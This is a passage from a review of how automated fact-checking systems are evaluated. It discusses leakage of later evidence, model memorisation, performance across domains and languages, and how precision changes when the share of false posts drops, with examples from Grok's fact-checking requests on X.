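- An old page shows new links. A 2016 article had a "related articles" section that mentioned a North Korean missile launch in December 2023.
- A page reports the wrong date. One page said that its last update was in 2020, but it mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
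- A page leaves something out. A CNN timeline of the conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 and mentions no war, so a reader can infer that none had broken out by 2024.

A search engine's ranking can also reveal what happened later. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "October 7" limited to pages from before 2022. The top results are about conflict in the Middle East, though the date became associated with it only after the Hamas attack in 2023. Even if the pages haven't changed since before 2022, today's search engine ranks them highly because of what people know now. Saving copies of old pages, as El Lahib and colleagues recommend, won't prevent this if a current search engine still ranks them.

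The effect of later information on a model's forecasts was measured on 93 questions from 2025 for which at least one page contained the answer. The forecasts were graded by Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, so lower is better and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Pages with no later information barely improved the model's score, from 0.244 without any pages to 0.242. With pages that contained major later information or the answer itself, it scored 0.108.

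These were the worst-affected questions, and forecasting is probably more vulnerable to leaks than fact-checking, because almost any later report on a forecast event gives the outcome, while most claims are about the past or the present. But fact-checkers publish rulings on claims, and a search with a faulty date limit can find those rulings. Results from systems that searched the live web for AVeriTeC claims under a date limit, such as ClaimCheck's 76.4%, may therefore be a little too high.

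### How much later evidence raises the score

Lu and Setiawan tried to measure how much later evidence AVeriTeC contains despite its safeguards. The dataset doesn't record when its evidence pages first appeared, so they looked for dates in the pages' web addresses and code. They found a date they trusted for 2,232 of the 5,565 answers attached to supported and refuted claims. Of those 2,232 answers, 419 (18.8%) came from pages published after the claim. Lu and Setiawan didn't check a sample of the dates by hand, so this figure is also approximate.

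They then asked Qwen3-14B, an open language model, to judge 2,513 claims with up to five pieces of evidence for each. In one condition, the evidence could be any that AVeriTeC records for the claim. In the other, it had to come from pages that they could date to before the claim. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Claims | Number | Evidence dated before the claim | All evidence | Gain in points |
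|---|---|---|---|---|
| With no evidence dated before the claim | 1,361 | 74.6 | 83.5 | 9.0 |
| With some evidence dated before the claim | 1,152 | 82.4 | 85.5 | 3.1 |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2 | 84.4 | 6.3 |

Lu and Setiawan regard the 3.1 points as strict hindsight, because the model had evidence for these claims in both conditions and only the dates differed. They call the figure an upper bound, since the stricter condition also removes pages that they couldn't date. The 3.1-point gap applies to fewer than half of the claims, so it accounts for about 1.4 of the 6.3 points overall (3.1 × 1,152/2,513).

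The other 4.9 points come from claims for which the model had no evidence in the stricter condition. For these claims, the experiment can't separate later evidence from evidence of unknown date. When building AVeriTeC, Schlichtkrull and colleagues saved every evidence page in the Internet Archive, so a page's archive date is often later than the claim even if the page is older. Lu and Setiawan don't treat a late archive date as proof of late publication, but they still exclude the page. Of the evidence the model saw in the unrestricted condition, only 7.7% came from pages with a trusted date after the claim. About 60% came from pages with only a late archive date or no date. If these pages are like the dated ones, about four in five are older than the claim, and the true effect of hindsight is well below 6.3 points.

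Lu and Setiawan repeated the test on QuanTemp++, a collection of about 15,000 real-world claims involving numbers, and the two conditions differed by only 0.05 points. In *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition*, V, Prabhu and Anand (2025) describe how they tried to keep later evidence out of the collection by using a search engine's date limit and removing results from more than 150 fact-checking sites. Lu and Setiawan found that only 4.1% of the evidence was later than the claim, and that the model saw the same evidence in both conditions for 70% of claims. The model also did about as well with no evidence at all. The small difference therefore doesn't show that the model would ignore later evidence if it had more.

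That 4.1% may also be too low. The dates for QuanTemp++ come mainly from web addresses and the search engine's snippets, which wouldn't show that a page had been updated. A date limit also can't remove the help that came from the search queries. V and colleagues had a language model write these from the fact-checkers' published explanations, so knowledge of the answer in effect guided the search. They acknowledge that a system in use couldn't do this, and they trained a smaller model to write queries from the claim alone.

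### What a model remembers

To test for memorised outcomes, Lu and Setiawan gave Qwen3-14B 2,554 AVeriTeC claims without evidence and asked whether each was true or false. They then replaced the names of people, places and dates with placeholders and asked again. A model that judges a claim by its wording should give much the same answers, while one that remembers the event should do worse:

| | Names shown | Names hidden |
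|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.710 | 0.678 |
| Recall on supported claims | 0.421 | 0.131 |
| Recall on refuted claims | 0.846 | 0.937 |

Accuracy barely changed when the names were hidden, because the model recognised far fewer true claims but rejected more false ones. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that names hardly matter. With the names hidden, the model did no better than always answering "false", which would have scored 0.679.

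It is less clear that the model was remembering things from after the claim. One of the true claims was "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19". With the names masked, it said that one placeholder had developed a new vaccine to fight another, because the software that found the names had taken COVID-19 for a person. The model's confidence that the claim was true fell from 1.00 to 0.00. But no fact-checker could judge the masked version either, and a careful one would answer "not enough information", which the model wasn't allowed to do. Masking removes the information needed to check a claim properly, as well as any cue to a remembered outcome.

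Lu and Setiawan anticipated this objection and ran the same test on GPT-2-XL, an old model whose training text ended in December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims were made. It can't have memorized what happened, so any drop in its recall would be due to the missing information. Its recall on supported claims instead rose from 0.394 to 0.686, and they conclude that most of Qwen's drop is due to memory.

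GPT-2-XL is a weak comparison, though. Even with the names shown, its accuracy was 0.606, worse than always answering "false". Those figures imply that it recognised about 71% of the false claims and 39% of the true ones, which is not much better than guessing at random. A model this close to chance has little accuracy to lose when the names are removed, so its results can't show how much a competent checker would lose.

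A more persuasive check compared the effect of hiding names on true and false claims. Qwen's confidence fell about three times as much on true claims as on false ones, while GPT-2-XL's shifted by about the same amount on both. Phi-4, another recent model, behaved like Qwen. This is good evidence that the newer models retain information about these particular events. But most true claims describe something that had already happened. If Russia announced its vaccine before someone made the claim, recalling the announcement isn't hindsight, even though the model doesn't have to search for it. Hiding names can't separate what people knew at the time from what they learned later.

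Lu and Setiawan also tried to remove remembered outcomes from a small classifier built on Qwen's internal representation of each claim. Shrinking that representation worked better than penalising the classifier for encoding the outcome. On AVeriTeC, shrinking it from eight numbers to one cut their measure of leaked outcomes from 0.168 to 0.029, but macro-F1 fell from 0.607 to 0.512. Nothing they tried removed the last 0.03 or so.

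### FEVER and the Wikipedia that models have read

FEVER has no later evidence in the usual sense, because Thorne and colleagues had annotators write the claims from existing Wikipedia pages. Comparisons of datasets mark leaked evidence as "not applicable" for it. But the evidence is in the training text of current models, so a model that answers without searching may have been trained on the same page the annotator used.

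Researchers at first treated this as an opportunity. *Language Models as Fact Checkers?* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2020) proposed using a language model's stored knowledge instead of a search. The model did better than random guessing on FEVER without training on the task, and after training it was comparable to standard baselines, though not to the best systems that searched. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) tested the language model Gopher on FEVER with the claim alone and again with the gold evidence, to separate the model's stored knowledge from its ability to compare two texts.

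With current models, the first of those tests measures little besides memory of Wikipedia. GPT-4o scores 88.70% on supported and refuted claims without seeing any evidence. Selecting claims by date cannot fix this, because every FEVER claim is from 2018 or earlier. Newer knowledge can also lower a model's score, because FEVER's verdicts depend on Wikipedia as it was in June 2017, and a model that correctly remembers a later championship or election can be marked wrong. As with scores on real-world claims, readers therefore need to see the same model's score without evidence beside its FEVER score.

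### Claims newer than the model

One remedy is to test a model only on claims made after its knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends. The test set of AVerImaTeC, the 2026 competition on claims with pictures, ends in March 2025. Cao and colleagues found that only 22 of its 352 claims were made after the January 2025 cutoff of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that the winning team, HUMANE, used. Most teams did better on these newer claims. HUMANE scored 72.7% on them and 53.3% on the rest.

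Cao and colleagues suggest that evidence on recent events is easier to find. That may be true, but 22 claims are too few to show it. The 72.7% figure represents 16 claims, and a single claim changes it by 4.5 percentage points. The January date also has no special meaning for teams that used other models. The result is therefore not evidence that memory is unimportant.

VeriTaS, which adds new claims every quarter, is large enough for a better test. Its verdicts run from −1 for a false or misleading claim to +1 for a sound one, and the error is the average squared difference between the system's verdict and the benchmark's. Rothermel and colleagues ran several models without web search on claims from 2020 to early 2026. The error averaged roughly 0.6 for claims from before a model's cutoff and more than 0.8 for later ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from about 0.3 to more than 0.7. The error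 also rose on text-only claims, so the growing share of video claims, which are harder, doesn't fully explain the increase.

On claims from the first quarter of 2026, after the cutoff of every model tested, Claude Opus 4.6 got 62.2% of verdicts right without web search and 89.6% with it, a gain of 27 points. On the old AVeriTeC claims, the later Claude Opus 4.8 gained only 6 points from the gold evidence. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, but the smaller gain is what one would expect if models remember the old claims. Part of the gain from search may come from pages published after the claims, since excluding them depends on dates that are hard to verify.

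Models can still do well on new claims without evidence. Gemini 3 Flash got 81.4% of the 2026 verdicts right without searching, on a set where half of the claims are sound. Its training data can't have covered later events. It may have relied on older knowledge, on how the pictures looked or on the wording of the sound claims, most of which were written by language models. Rothermel and colleagues acknowledge that the style of those claims could give them away, but they found no noticeable sign that it did.

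He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, looked at the part played by older knowledge. They collected 901 English-language claims from the last three months of 2025 and had six models write a fact-check of each one from memory. They then measured how closely the evidence in the model's article matched the evidence in the real one, using METEOR and two measures of similarity in meaning. If a claim passed the threshold on all three, they called it contaminated for that model. Between 17.09% and 29.30% of the claims were contaminated, depending on the model, and four examples show why:

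- Ronald Reagan signed a law in 1986 that requires emergency rooms to treat people regardless of immigration status. The claim is from November 2025, but the law is not.
- An English town cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. This happened in Scarborough in 2022 and people were sharing it again.
- British residents over 60 can get a free television licence for life. The rules that refute this date from 2020.
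- Barron Trump has announced that he will run for the Senate in 2028. He was born in 2006 and senators have to be at least 30.

The next step was to have each model check the claims with DEFAME, which can search the web. The last column of the table covers 154 claims that were uncontaminated for all six models:

| Model | Contaminated claims (%) | Macro-F1 on those (%) | Macro-F1 on the rest (%) | Accuracy on the 154 clean claims (%) |
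|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17.1 | 57.7 | 52.8 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.0 | 56.4 | 46.8 | 49.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 22.9 | 61.1 | 52.5 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 20.1 | 61.2 | 49.9 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.3 | 54.8 | 52.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 29.3 | 57.5 | 47.2 | 62.3 |

Every model did worse on the claims it couldn't support from memory, by up to 11.34 points of macro-F1, though the drops for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 could be due to chance. The ranking also changed, with Gemini 3.0 Flash best on the contaminated claims and GPT-5.2 best on the rest.

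He and colleagues see this as contamination inflating the scores, but a claim that a model can support from memory may also be easier for anyone to check. The walrus story, for example, was in the news, and a search would quickly find the reports. Their labels are also imperfect, since the two measures of meaning agreed with human judges 76% and 82% of the time on a sample of 180 claims. The developers of Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 haven't published a cutoff, so some of the claims may not be new to those models.

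Whether the Senate example should count as contamination is also debatable. A journalist could legitimately refute the claim in the same way, by combining a birthday with the constitution. Such claims should be left out of a test of how well a system searches, but they belong in a test of whether it can judge new rumours, because many new rumours are about old facts.

On the 154 clean claims, none of the six models had a macro-F1 above 56%. Refuted claims make up 68.2% of this set, so a program that always answers "refuted" would be more accurate than any of the models, although its macro-F1 would be only about 27%. He and colleagues picked these claims for being hard to answer from memory, so the models would score higher on a typical day's rumours.

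Flaws in the systems may not be the only reason for low scores on claims like these. Lu and Setiawan point out that if false claims usually spread before anyone has published good evidence against them, there is a limit to how well any system can score using only evidence from before the claim. Many false claims have no counter-evidence, so the limit could be low, but no one has measured it across datasets.

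## How scores change when the subject matter changes

A rumour can be about anything, but researchers usually build and test a fact-checking system on a single dataset. Pan, Zhang and Kan (2023), in *Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification*, collected 11 datasets from six fields and found that models generalised poorly from one to another. In August 2026, Usmanova and colleagues ran both steps of the pipeline, retrieval and verdict, on four datasets:

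| Dataset | Claims | Evidence to search | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | Public claims that journalists checked | 32,818 web pages | 4 |
| SciFact | Biomedical claims written by experts | 5,183 abstracts of research papers | 3 |
| ClimateFEVER | Climate claims from the internet | 5,240 Wikipedia passages | 4 |
| ClimateCheck | Climate claims worded like social media posts | 394,269 abstracts of research papers | 3 |

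Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and Bulian (2020) built the third of these, *CLIMATE-FEVER*, by applying FEVER's method to claims that people really made. Even with help from climate scientists, they found it "no easy task". FEVER itself was too large for Usmanova and colleagues' computing budget.

They compared nine models. One guesses at random. Two are simple classifiers that look only at which words the claim contains, and two are small neural networks, DistilRoBERTa and Longformer, trained on the claims alone. Llama 3.1, in a smaller and a larger size, judged the claims once without evidence and once with documents found by word matching. The last two are CTU AIC and SANCTUARY, which came first and second in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition. The table gives macro-F1 in per cent for most of them:

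| Model | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateFEVER | ClimateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 23.3 | 33.2 | 21.8 | 32.8 |
| Word-based classifier, claim only | 37.1 | 39.6 | 36.8 | 59.5 |
| Longformer, claim only | 37.8 | 43.8 | 29.2 | 60.7 |
| Llama 70B, claim only | 43.4 | 39.3 | 17.5 | 44.8 |
| Llama 70B, with retrieved evidence | 43.2 | 44.9 | 34.7 | 32.0 |
| SANCTUARY | 48.2 | 70.0 | 38.9 | 31.4 |
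| CTU AIC | 37.1 | 48.2 | 33.6 | 28.7 |

SANCTUARY has the best score on SciFact, AVeriTeC and ClimateFEVER, but does no better than guessing on ClimateCheck. Its score falls from 70.0 on SciFact to 31.4 on ClimateCheck. Scores on different datasets aren't directly comparable, because guessing does better with three verdicts than with four, but SANCTUARY's lead over guessing also varies. It is 37 points on SciFact, 25 on AVeriTeC and 17 on ClimateFEVER, where the simple classifier is only two points behind SANCTUARY.

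The two competition systems also rank differently depending on the measure. On AVeriTeC, SANCTUARY got 70.9% of verdicts right and CTU AIC 60.6%. When Usmanova and colleagues also required matching evidence, using the old METEOR rule, CTU AIC scored 53.6% and SANCTUARY 22.0%. METEOR scores had almost no relation to how people rated the evidence in 2024, so CTU AIC's higher score is weak evidence that it finds better sources. On the two climate datasets, CTU AIC is slightly ahead on accuracy and SANCTUARY on macro-F1. The ClimateFEVER scores fit a test set of 154 claims, so the accuracy gap there is about one claim.

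### How much better evidence would help

Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points when Usmanova and colleagues gave the two Llama models the gold evidence instead of documents found by word matching. This is one reason to think that retrieval is the main bottleneck. The gains were largest on ClimateFEVER, where a verdict often depends on several Wikipedia passages.

That is a large effect, but it comes from comparing very basic search with perfect evidence in two models from 2024. Once a system's search is decent, how it judges the evidence can matter more, as in the competition systems' results on SciFact. CTU AIC found 73% of the relevant abstracts in its first five results and SANCTUARY found 65%, against 22% for word matching. Yet CTU AIC's macro-F1 was 22 points lower than SANCTUARY's, mostly because it was bad at recognising claims with not enough information (an F1 of 0.18 against 0.67).

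A frontier model gives a more complicated picture. Claude Opus 4.8, which lost 43 points on AVeriTeC when it got poor search results, did this on 55 ClimateCheck claims:

| What the model saw | Verdicts right |
|---|---|
| Only the claim | 38 of 55 |
| The claim and evidence from word matching | 33 of 55 |
| The same, with a second search if the model asked for one | 31 of 55 |
| The claim and the gold evidence | 39 of 55 |

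On ClimateCheck, gold evidence led to only one more correct verdict than no evidence. The second search, which returned eight passages instead of three, raised the number of correct verdicts on AVeriTeC from 24 to 30 of 63 but did not help on ClimateCheck. It was a weak imitation of a search agent, because Opus requested it for only about a quarter of the AVeriTeC claims and a third of the ClimateCheck claims.

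Some of the harm from bad evidence may come from the instructions. Usmanova and colleagues' prompt for the Llama models defines "not enough information" as evidence that is insufficient to decide. A model that follows this definition literally should give that verdict when it gets three irrelevant passages, even if it could have correctly judged the claim false without them, and the scoring counts the verdict as wrong. They report that too many "not enough information" verdicts were the language models' main error on informal and scientific claims. For a fact-checker, this error is a much smaller problem than a false claim labelled true or a true claim labelled false.

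### Why ignoring the evidence won on ClimateCheck

On ClimateCheck, the simple classifier got 60.2% of verdicts right without any evidence, while the two competition systems got less than 40% right. Usmanova and colleagues attribute this to poor retrieved evidence and to the wording of the claims, which is often enough to predict the label.

The first reason is well supported. No system found more than 12% of the relevant abstracts in its first five results. Claims and their gold evidence share few words, with an average overlap of 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.122 on ClimateFEVER. For example, a search for evidence on the post "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast" returns a paper about sea-surface temperature.

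Many of the relevant abstracts can be found. In *The ClimateCheck Shared Task* (Abu Ahmad, Usmanova and Rehm, 2025), a competition on the same 394,269 abstracts, the winning team found 45% of the relevant ones in its first five results and 66% in its first ten. The team used word matching to select 5,000 candidates per claim, then re-ranked them with models trained on ClimateCheck examples. The test claims differ, but the fourfold gap is probably mostly due to that training.

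The second reason is correct but incomplete, and the way the dataset was made suggests where the cues come from. *The ClimateCheck Dataset* (Abu Ahmad, Usmanova and Rehm, 2025) describes a pool of 1,325 claims, of which only 438 came from Reddit and Twitter. The rest were more formal claims, mostly from news articles, that the language model Gemini rewrote as tweets. Gemini turned a sentence about shrinking Arctic sea ice into a tweet that begins "The Arctic sea ice is in trouble!" and ends in hashtags. It added "Apparently" and a thinking-face emoji to a claim blaming the Earth's orbit for global warming. If tweets with an alarmed tone tend to make true claims and those with a knowing tone tend to make false ones, a classifier can learn that pattern without learning any climate science. The pool also includes 741 claims from ClimateFEVER, so the study's two climate datasets aren't independent.

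Another, simpler explanation, which Usmanova and colleagues don't discuss, is that the same claim may appear in both training and testing. Each label in ClimateCheck applies to a pair of one claim and one abstract, and a claim can be in several pairs. Usmanova and colleagues count 3,199 claims in the dataset, but Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues (2026), in *ClimateCheck 2026*, count 958. *ClimateCheck 2026* reports 3,023 training pairs and 176 test claims, which add up to 3,199. The claim-only scores also fit whole numbers out of 605, which is a fifth of 3,023, rounded up. It therefore looks as if Usmanova and colleagues divided the pairs at random between training and testing.

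If so, most test claims were also in the training data:

1. The 782 training claims have 3,023 pairs, or about four each.
2. Suppose one of a claim's four pairs is in the test set. Each of the other three has roughly an 80% chance of being in the training set.
3. The chance that none of them is there is 0.2³, or less than 1%.

A classifier could then recognise the claim and repeat its label from training. This can't explain the results of the claim-only Llama models, which were not trained on the dataset and scored lower (about 53% accuracy), but it could account for much of the trained models' lead.

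Labelling pairs also causes problems for the evidence-reading systems. The label "not enough information" means only that the paired abstract doesn't settle the claim, so a system that finds a better abstract and correctly answers "supported" could be marked wrong.

### Which findings hold up

The ClimateCheck scores are the weakest part of the study. The Llama models' accuracies with evidence correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 142 but not out of 605, so the runs with and without evidence seem to cover different items, although Usmanova and colleagues present them as a matched comparison. SANCTUARY's AVeriTeC score on ClimateCheck is 46.0%, but its accuracy is 37.0%. Under the competition's definition, the AVeriTeC score cannot exceed accuracy, because a claim counts only if the verdict is right.

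SANCTUARY's headline macro-F1 on ClimateCheck is also inconsistent with the study's appendix. The reported figure is 0.31, but the appendix lists F1 scores of 0.71, 0.45 and 0.37 for the three verdicts, which average 0.51. On the other three datasets, averaging the per-verdict scores of the four evidence-reading systems gives the reported figures to within about one point. On ClimateCheck, the same calculation gives the larger Llama model 0.50 with evidence and 0.45 without, so evidence would have helped that model.

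The two competition systems that failed were built for AVeriTeC. In explaining the failure, Usmanova and colleagues mistakenly say that the systems were developed on FEVER-style encyclopaedic claims, perhaps because the competition's workshop is named after FEVER. CTU AIC computes a numerical representation of every document it might search. This works for a competition where each claim comes with several hundred readable pages, but the search did not scale to ClimateCheck's 394,269 abstracts. Its low score on ClimateCheck therefore reflects a design limit more than a difficulty with climate science.

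Even if the correct figure for SANCTUARY is 0.51, it did much worse on ClimateCheck than on SciFact, and none of these problems affects its weak result on ClimateFEVER. A high rank on one dataset is therefore poor evidence of a high rank on another. Whether the subject matter caused these differences is less clear, because the datasets also differ in who wrote the claims, what the evidence is and how reliable the labels are. The part of AVeriTeC that Usmanova and colleagues tested has only six climate claims, and SANCTUARY got five of them right.

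Small score differences mean little on any of the four datasets. Two Claude models reviewed 40 of the systems' errors, and each attributed 38% of them to a wrong or debatable label. The models agreed only moderately, and they may share blind spots. Still, it seems wise to treat differences of less than five points as noise, as Usmanova and colleagues do.

### Claims that research papers can't refute

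Systems designed for climate claims do much better. The best team in the 2026 ClimateCheck competition, ClimateSense, reached an F1 of 0.740 on annotator-labelled pairs using gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that it had not trained for the task. This F1 weights each verdict by how common it is, so it isn't comparable with macro-F1. The 2025 winner had scored 0.725 on the same test with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Although the organisers had almost tripled the training data, ClimateSense found slightly fewer of the relevant abstracts than the 2025 winner.

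The errors resemble those seen on FEVER. ClimateSense labelled 27% of the "not enough information" pairs as "supports". "Refutes" was the hardest label, and one team's system gave the label "supports" to 39% of the pairs where the abstract refuted the claim. That error would most worry someone checking disinformation, because it presents evidence against a claim as evidence for it.

Abu Ahmad and colleagues also sorted the claims by their narrative about climate change and compared how often two systems refuted each kind. Claims that the effects of climate change aren't bad were the easiest to refute. Claims that climate solutions won't work, or that climate science and the climate movement are unreliable, were the hardest. Relevant abstracts were about equally easy to find for every kind.

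This makes sense, because whether a policy will work is partly a question of economics and values, and a scientific abstract is poorly suited to answering someone who distrusts scientists. The only claim for which no system found a relevant abstract in its first five results was an attack on scientists, alleging that the US weather agency NOAA "has adjusted past temperatures to look colder and recent ones warmer". The evidence on difficulty comes from only two systems and 176 test claims, so the ordering could change. But a system's average score on climate claims can hide a weakness on claims that attack the source of the evidence.

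Incomplete gold evidence distorts the ranking here too. The team that came last in retrieval returned five abstracts per claim, about four of which no annotator had judged. The official score counted these as useless, but when the organisers scored all the teams' unjudged abstracts automatically with a version of Ev2R, this team's scored highest. That result somewhat overstates the team's performance, because the score keeps only the best abstract for each claim, and a team with four unjudged abstracts has more chances of a high score than a team with two.

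### Claims about numbers

Many political claims summarise a large set of statistics. In August 2025, for example, Donald Trump said that Washington had 41 homicides per 100,000 people. No sentence in the city police's public crime records gives this rate, so a checker has to calculate it.

*CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill with 53,368 claims about 80 real databases. The average claim comes with 11 tables and 4.6 million records, about a hundred times more text than a model with a million-token limit could read at once. GPT-5 wrote the claims from questions whose answers were already known. For example, from a question about which five Californian cities have the lowest school enrolment, it wrote a false claim that names three other cities. Models could send up to 20 queries to the database before giving a verdict.

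Of the 30 models tested, 17 got fewer than 55% of the verdicts right, on a test where guessing gives 33%. The low scores partly reflect which models were tested, since most of the 17 are small (one has 1.7 billion parameters) and none of the 30 is a company's flagship model. The best, GPT-5 mini, reached 82.7%, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 with 80.9% and Gemini 3 Flash with 80.1%. Flagship models from late 2026 would probably do better.

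Without the database, GPT-5 mini got only 36.7% of ClaimDB's claims right. ClaimDB is therefore a much cleaner test of whether a model uses evidence than FEVER or the old AVeriTeC claims, which strong models can often judge from memory.

The models differed most on claims that can't be settled from the database. GPT-5 mini answered "not enough information" for 78% of these and almost never for other claims. Many of the weaker models gave that answer far too often. The smallest Qwen model gave it for nearly every claim, and so labelled 98% of the unanswerable ones correctly. Real unanswerable claims may be harder or easier than these, because Theologitis and colleagues' test set divides them equally among claims about things the database doesn't cover, "what if" claims, and opinions. A fact-checker would normally discard the last two kinds before starting.

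ClaimDB also gives systems the right database for each claim. To check Trump's further remark that Washington's rate was the highest "that we can find anywhere in the world", a fact-checker would first have to find comparable figures for other cities.

Numerical claims from fact-checking sites are a better guide to that wider problem, which was also the weak spot of the 2025 AVeriTeC winner. V and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the numerical claims in QuanTemp++ with different amounts of help:

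| What the model saw | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 63.2 | 50.7 |
| The claim and evidence collected from the web | 65.3 | 59.1 |
| The claim and the fact-checkers' own explanation | 69.7 | 62.9 |

Always giving the most common verdict would be right 57% of the time. Web evidence added only two points of accuracy but eight points of macro-F1, so it helped mainly with the less common verdicts. More surprisingly, the last row shows that the model still got three claims in ten wrong when it had a journalist's written justification for the verdict. Better retrieval couldn't have fixed those errors. RoBERTa is a small model from 2019, and a current one would presumably make fewer of them.

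One task in the 2026 CheckThat! lab focuses on reasoning from evidence to a verdict. Systems receive a numerical claim, the evidence and 20 attempts at reasoning by GPT-4o mini, and must pick out the attempts that lead to the right verdict. Struß and colleagues report that language models do worse on numerical claims than on other claims, and that numbers make people more likely to believe a claim. The task covers 8,000 claims in English, 3,260 in Arabic and 2,808 in Spanish.

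### Other languages

FEVER, AVeriTeC, SciFact and both climate datasets are in English. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) argues that current evaluations may overstate how reliable language models are because they rely so heavily on English political claims. It tested five models on claims in several languages and found significant gaps between languages and between topics. All the models made more mistakes on claims that sounded factual than on opinions.

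GPT-4o was the most accurate of the five models but declined to classify 43% of the claims. A moderator would still need someone to check those claims, and a model that can skip hard claims has an easier test than one that must answer them all. Four of the five models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Mixtral) are now at least two years old, so the size of the gaps has probably changed.

Gaps between languages are hard to measure well because datasets in different languages seldom use the same verdicts. *When Scale Meets Diversity* lists some with two verdicts, some with three and one with eleven. X-Fact, which has 31,000 claims from fact-checking sites in 25 languages, uses seven. A lower score in one language may just mean that its dataset has more verdicts. VeriTaS avoids this problem by rating claims in every language on the same scale.

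Even when scores in different languages use the same scale, the quality of the available evidence can differ. In the Latvian election study by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, AI assistants cited hostile sources far more often in Russian than in Latvian. A system that works well in one language may therefore retrieve much less reliable sources in another, even if its model processes both languages equally well.

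## How systems perform on live posts

A system's score on a test set depends partly on what share of the claims are false. In AVeriTeC, about 70% are false, because fact-checkers mostly publish checks of false claims. The share would be far lower for a system that checked everything people post.

Suppose a system flags 80% of false claims and also flags 20% of true ones by mistake. (Both figures are made up for illustration.) Its precision, the share of flagged claims that really are false, is

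precision = *cp* / (*cp* + *w*(1 − *p*))

where

- *p* is the share of all claims that are false;
- *c* is the share of false claims that the system flags, here 0.8;
- *w* is the share of true claims that it flags by mistake, here 0.2.

For 10,000 claims, this gives:

| | 70% of claims are false | 5% of claims are false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 5,600 of 7,000 | 400 of 500 |
| True claims flagged by mistake | 600 of 3,000 | 1,900 of 9,500 |
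| Precision | 90% | 17% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

The system is the same in both columns, and so is its accuracy. But nine in ten of its flags are right in the first column and only about one in six in the second. (The 5% is also just an example, since the true share differs between platforms and topics and is hard to measure.)

If a platform removed every flagged post from the second feed, it would take down 1,900 accurate posts along with 400 false ones. For nine in ten flags on that feed to be right, the system could wrongly flag no more than about one in 200 true posts, instead of one in five. No system described so far seems close to that rate.

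The same system could still help sort posts for human review. Reviewers would read 2,300 posts instead of 10,000, and one in six would be false instead of one in 20. They would never see the 100 false posts that the system missed, but a wrong flag would only take up some of a reviewer's time. Since a full check can take a day or more, 2,300 posts would still be far too many to check in full, so the system would also have to rank them.

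### What people ask chatbots to check

The mix changes again when people choose what to have checked. Users of X can reply to a post and ask Grok, the platform's chatbot, whether it is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 such requests in English to Grok and a rival chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

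Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, examined the posts those users doubted, using a 10% sample of requests from January and February 2026 that contained phrases such as "is this true". They kept the 29,294 questioned posts that were still online and weren't replies. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% of the posts true. On a mix like this, about 79% of the illustrative system's flags would be correct.

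The 51.4% could be somewhat off. About one questioned post in nine was no longer available when Wack and Warren collected the texts, and if people delete false posts more often than true ones, the remaining posts are more accurate overall than the ones users saw. Some requests were jokes or jibes, but excluding them raises the figure only to 53.2%. The larger problem is that the figure relies on Grok's own verdicts about which posts are true.

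Wack and Warren therefore had Perplexity judge a sample of the same posts. Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones, leaving out posts it couldn't settle. Scaled to 1,000 posts, that comes to roughly:

| | Perplexity: true | Perplexity: false |
|---|---|---|
| Grok: true (514 posts) | 433 | 81 |
| Grok: false (486 posts) | 98 | 388 |

If Perplexity were always right, Grok would have caught 388 of 469 false posts (83%) and wrongly labelled 98 of 531 true ones false (18%). At those rates, on a feed where 5% of posts are false, about 19% of Grok's "false" verdicts would be right. Perplexity also makes mistakes, and if the two chatbots share some of them, Grok is less accurate than the table shows.

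The table also leaves out the posts that Grok called neither true nor false. Of all the posts it answered, 20.0% got a mixed verdict and 2.1% got no verdict. Unclear cases are rare in AVeriTeC's 2025 test, but on X, a system that always answered "true" or "false" would do so on many posts where a careful answer would be mixed.

Renault and colleagues compared the chatbots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. The Grok bot agreed with the fact-checkers on 54.5% of ratings and Perplexity on 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another on 64.0%. Wack and Warren cite newer figures from the same project, based on 188 posts and three fact-checkers. In those figures, the Grok-3 model agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3%.

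Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker on 57.9% of live posts, and fact-checkers agreed with each other on about 59%. That is a respectable result, though agreement doesn't show that either was right. The best systems get 76% of AVeriTeC verdicts right, but human agreement is also higher on that benchmark, where two sets of annotators gave the same verdict on about 71% of claims. The lower agreement on live posts makes sense, because nobody has rewritten them to stand alone or removed the ones on which two annotators disagreed.

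In the first comparison, versions of Grok that the researchers accessed through its API also did better than the bot that replied on X. A model's benchmark score can therefore overstate how well a product built on it works.

Grok's median delay in answering was 59 seconds, just within the limit of one minute per claim that AVeriTeC's organisers set in 2025. Only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and the rest offered no evidence. Under the AVeriTeC score, a correct verdict without matching evidence earns no point, so most of these answers would probably fail even where the verdict was right.

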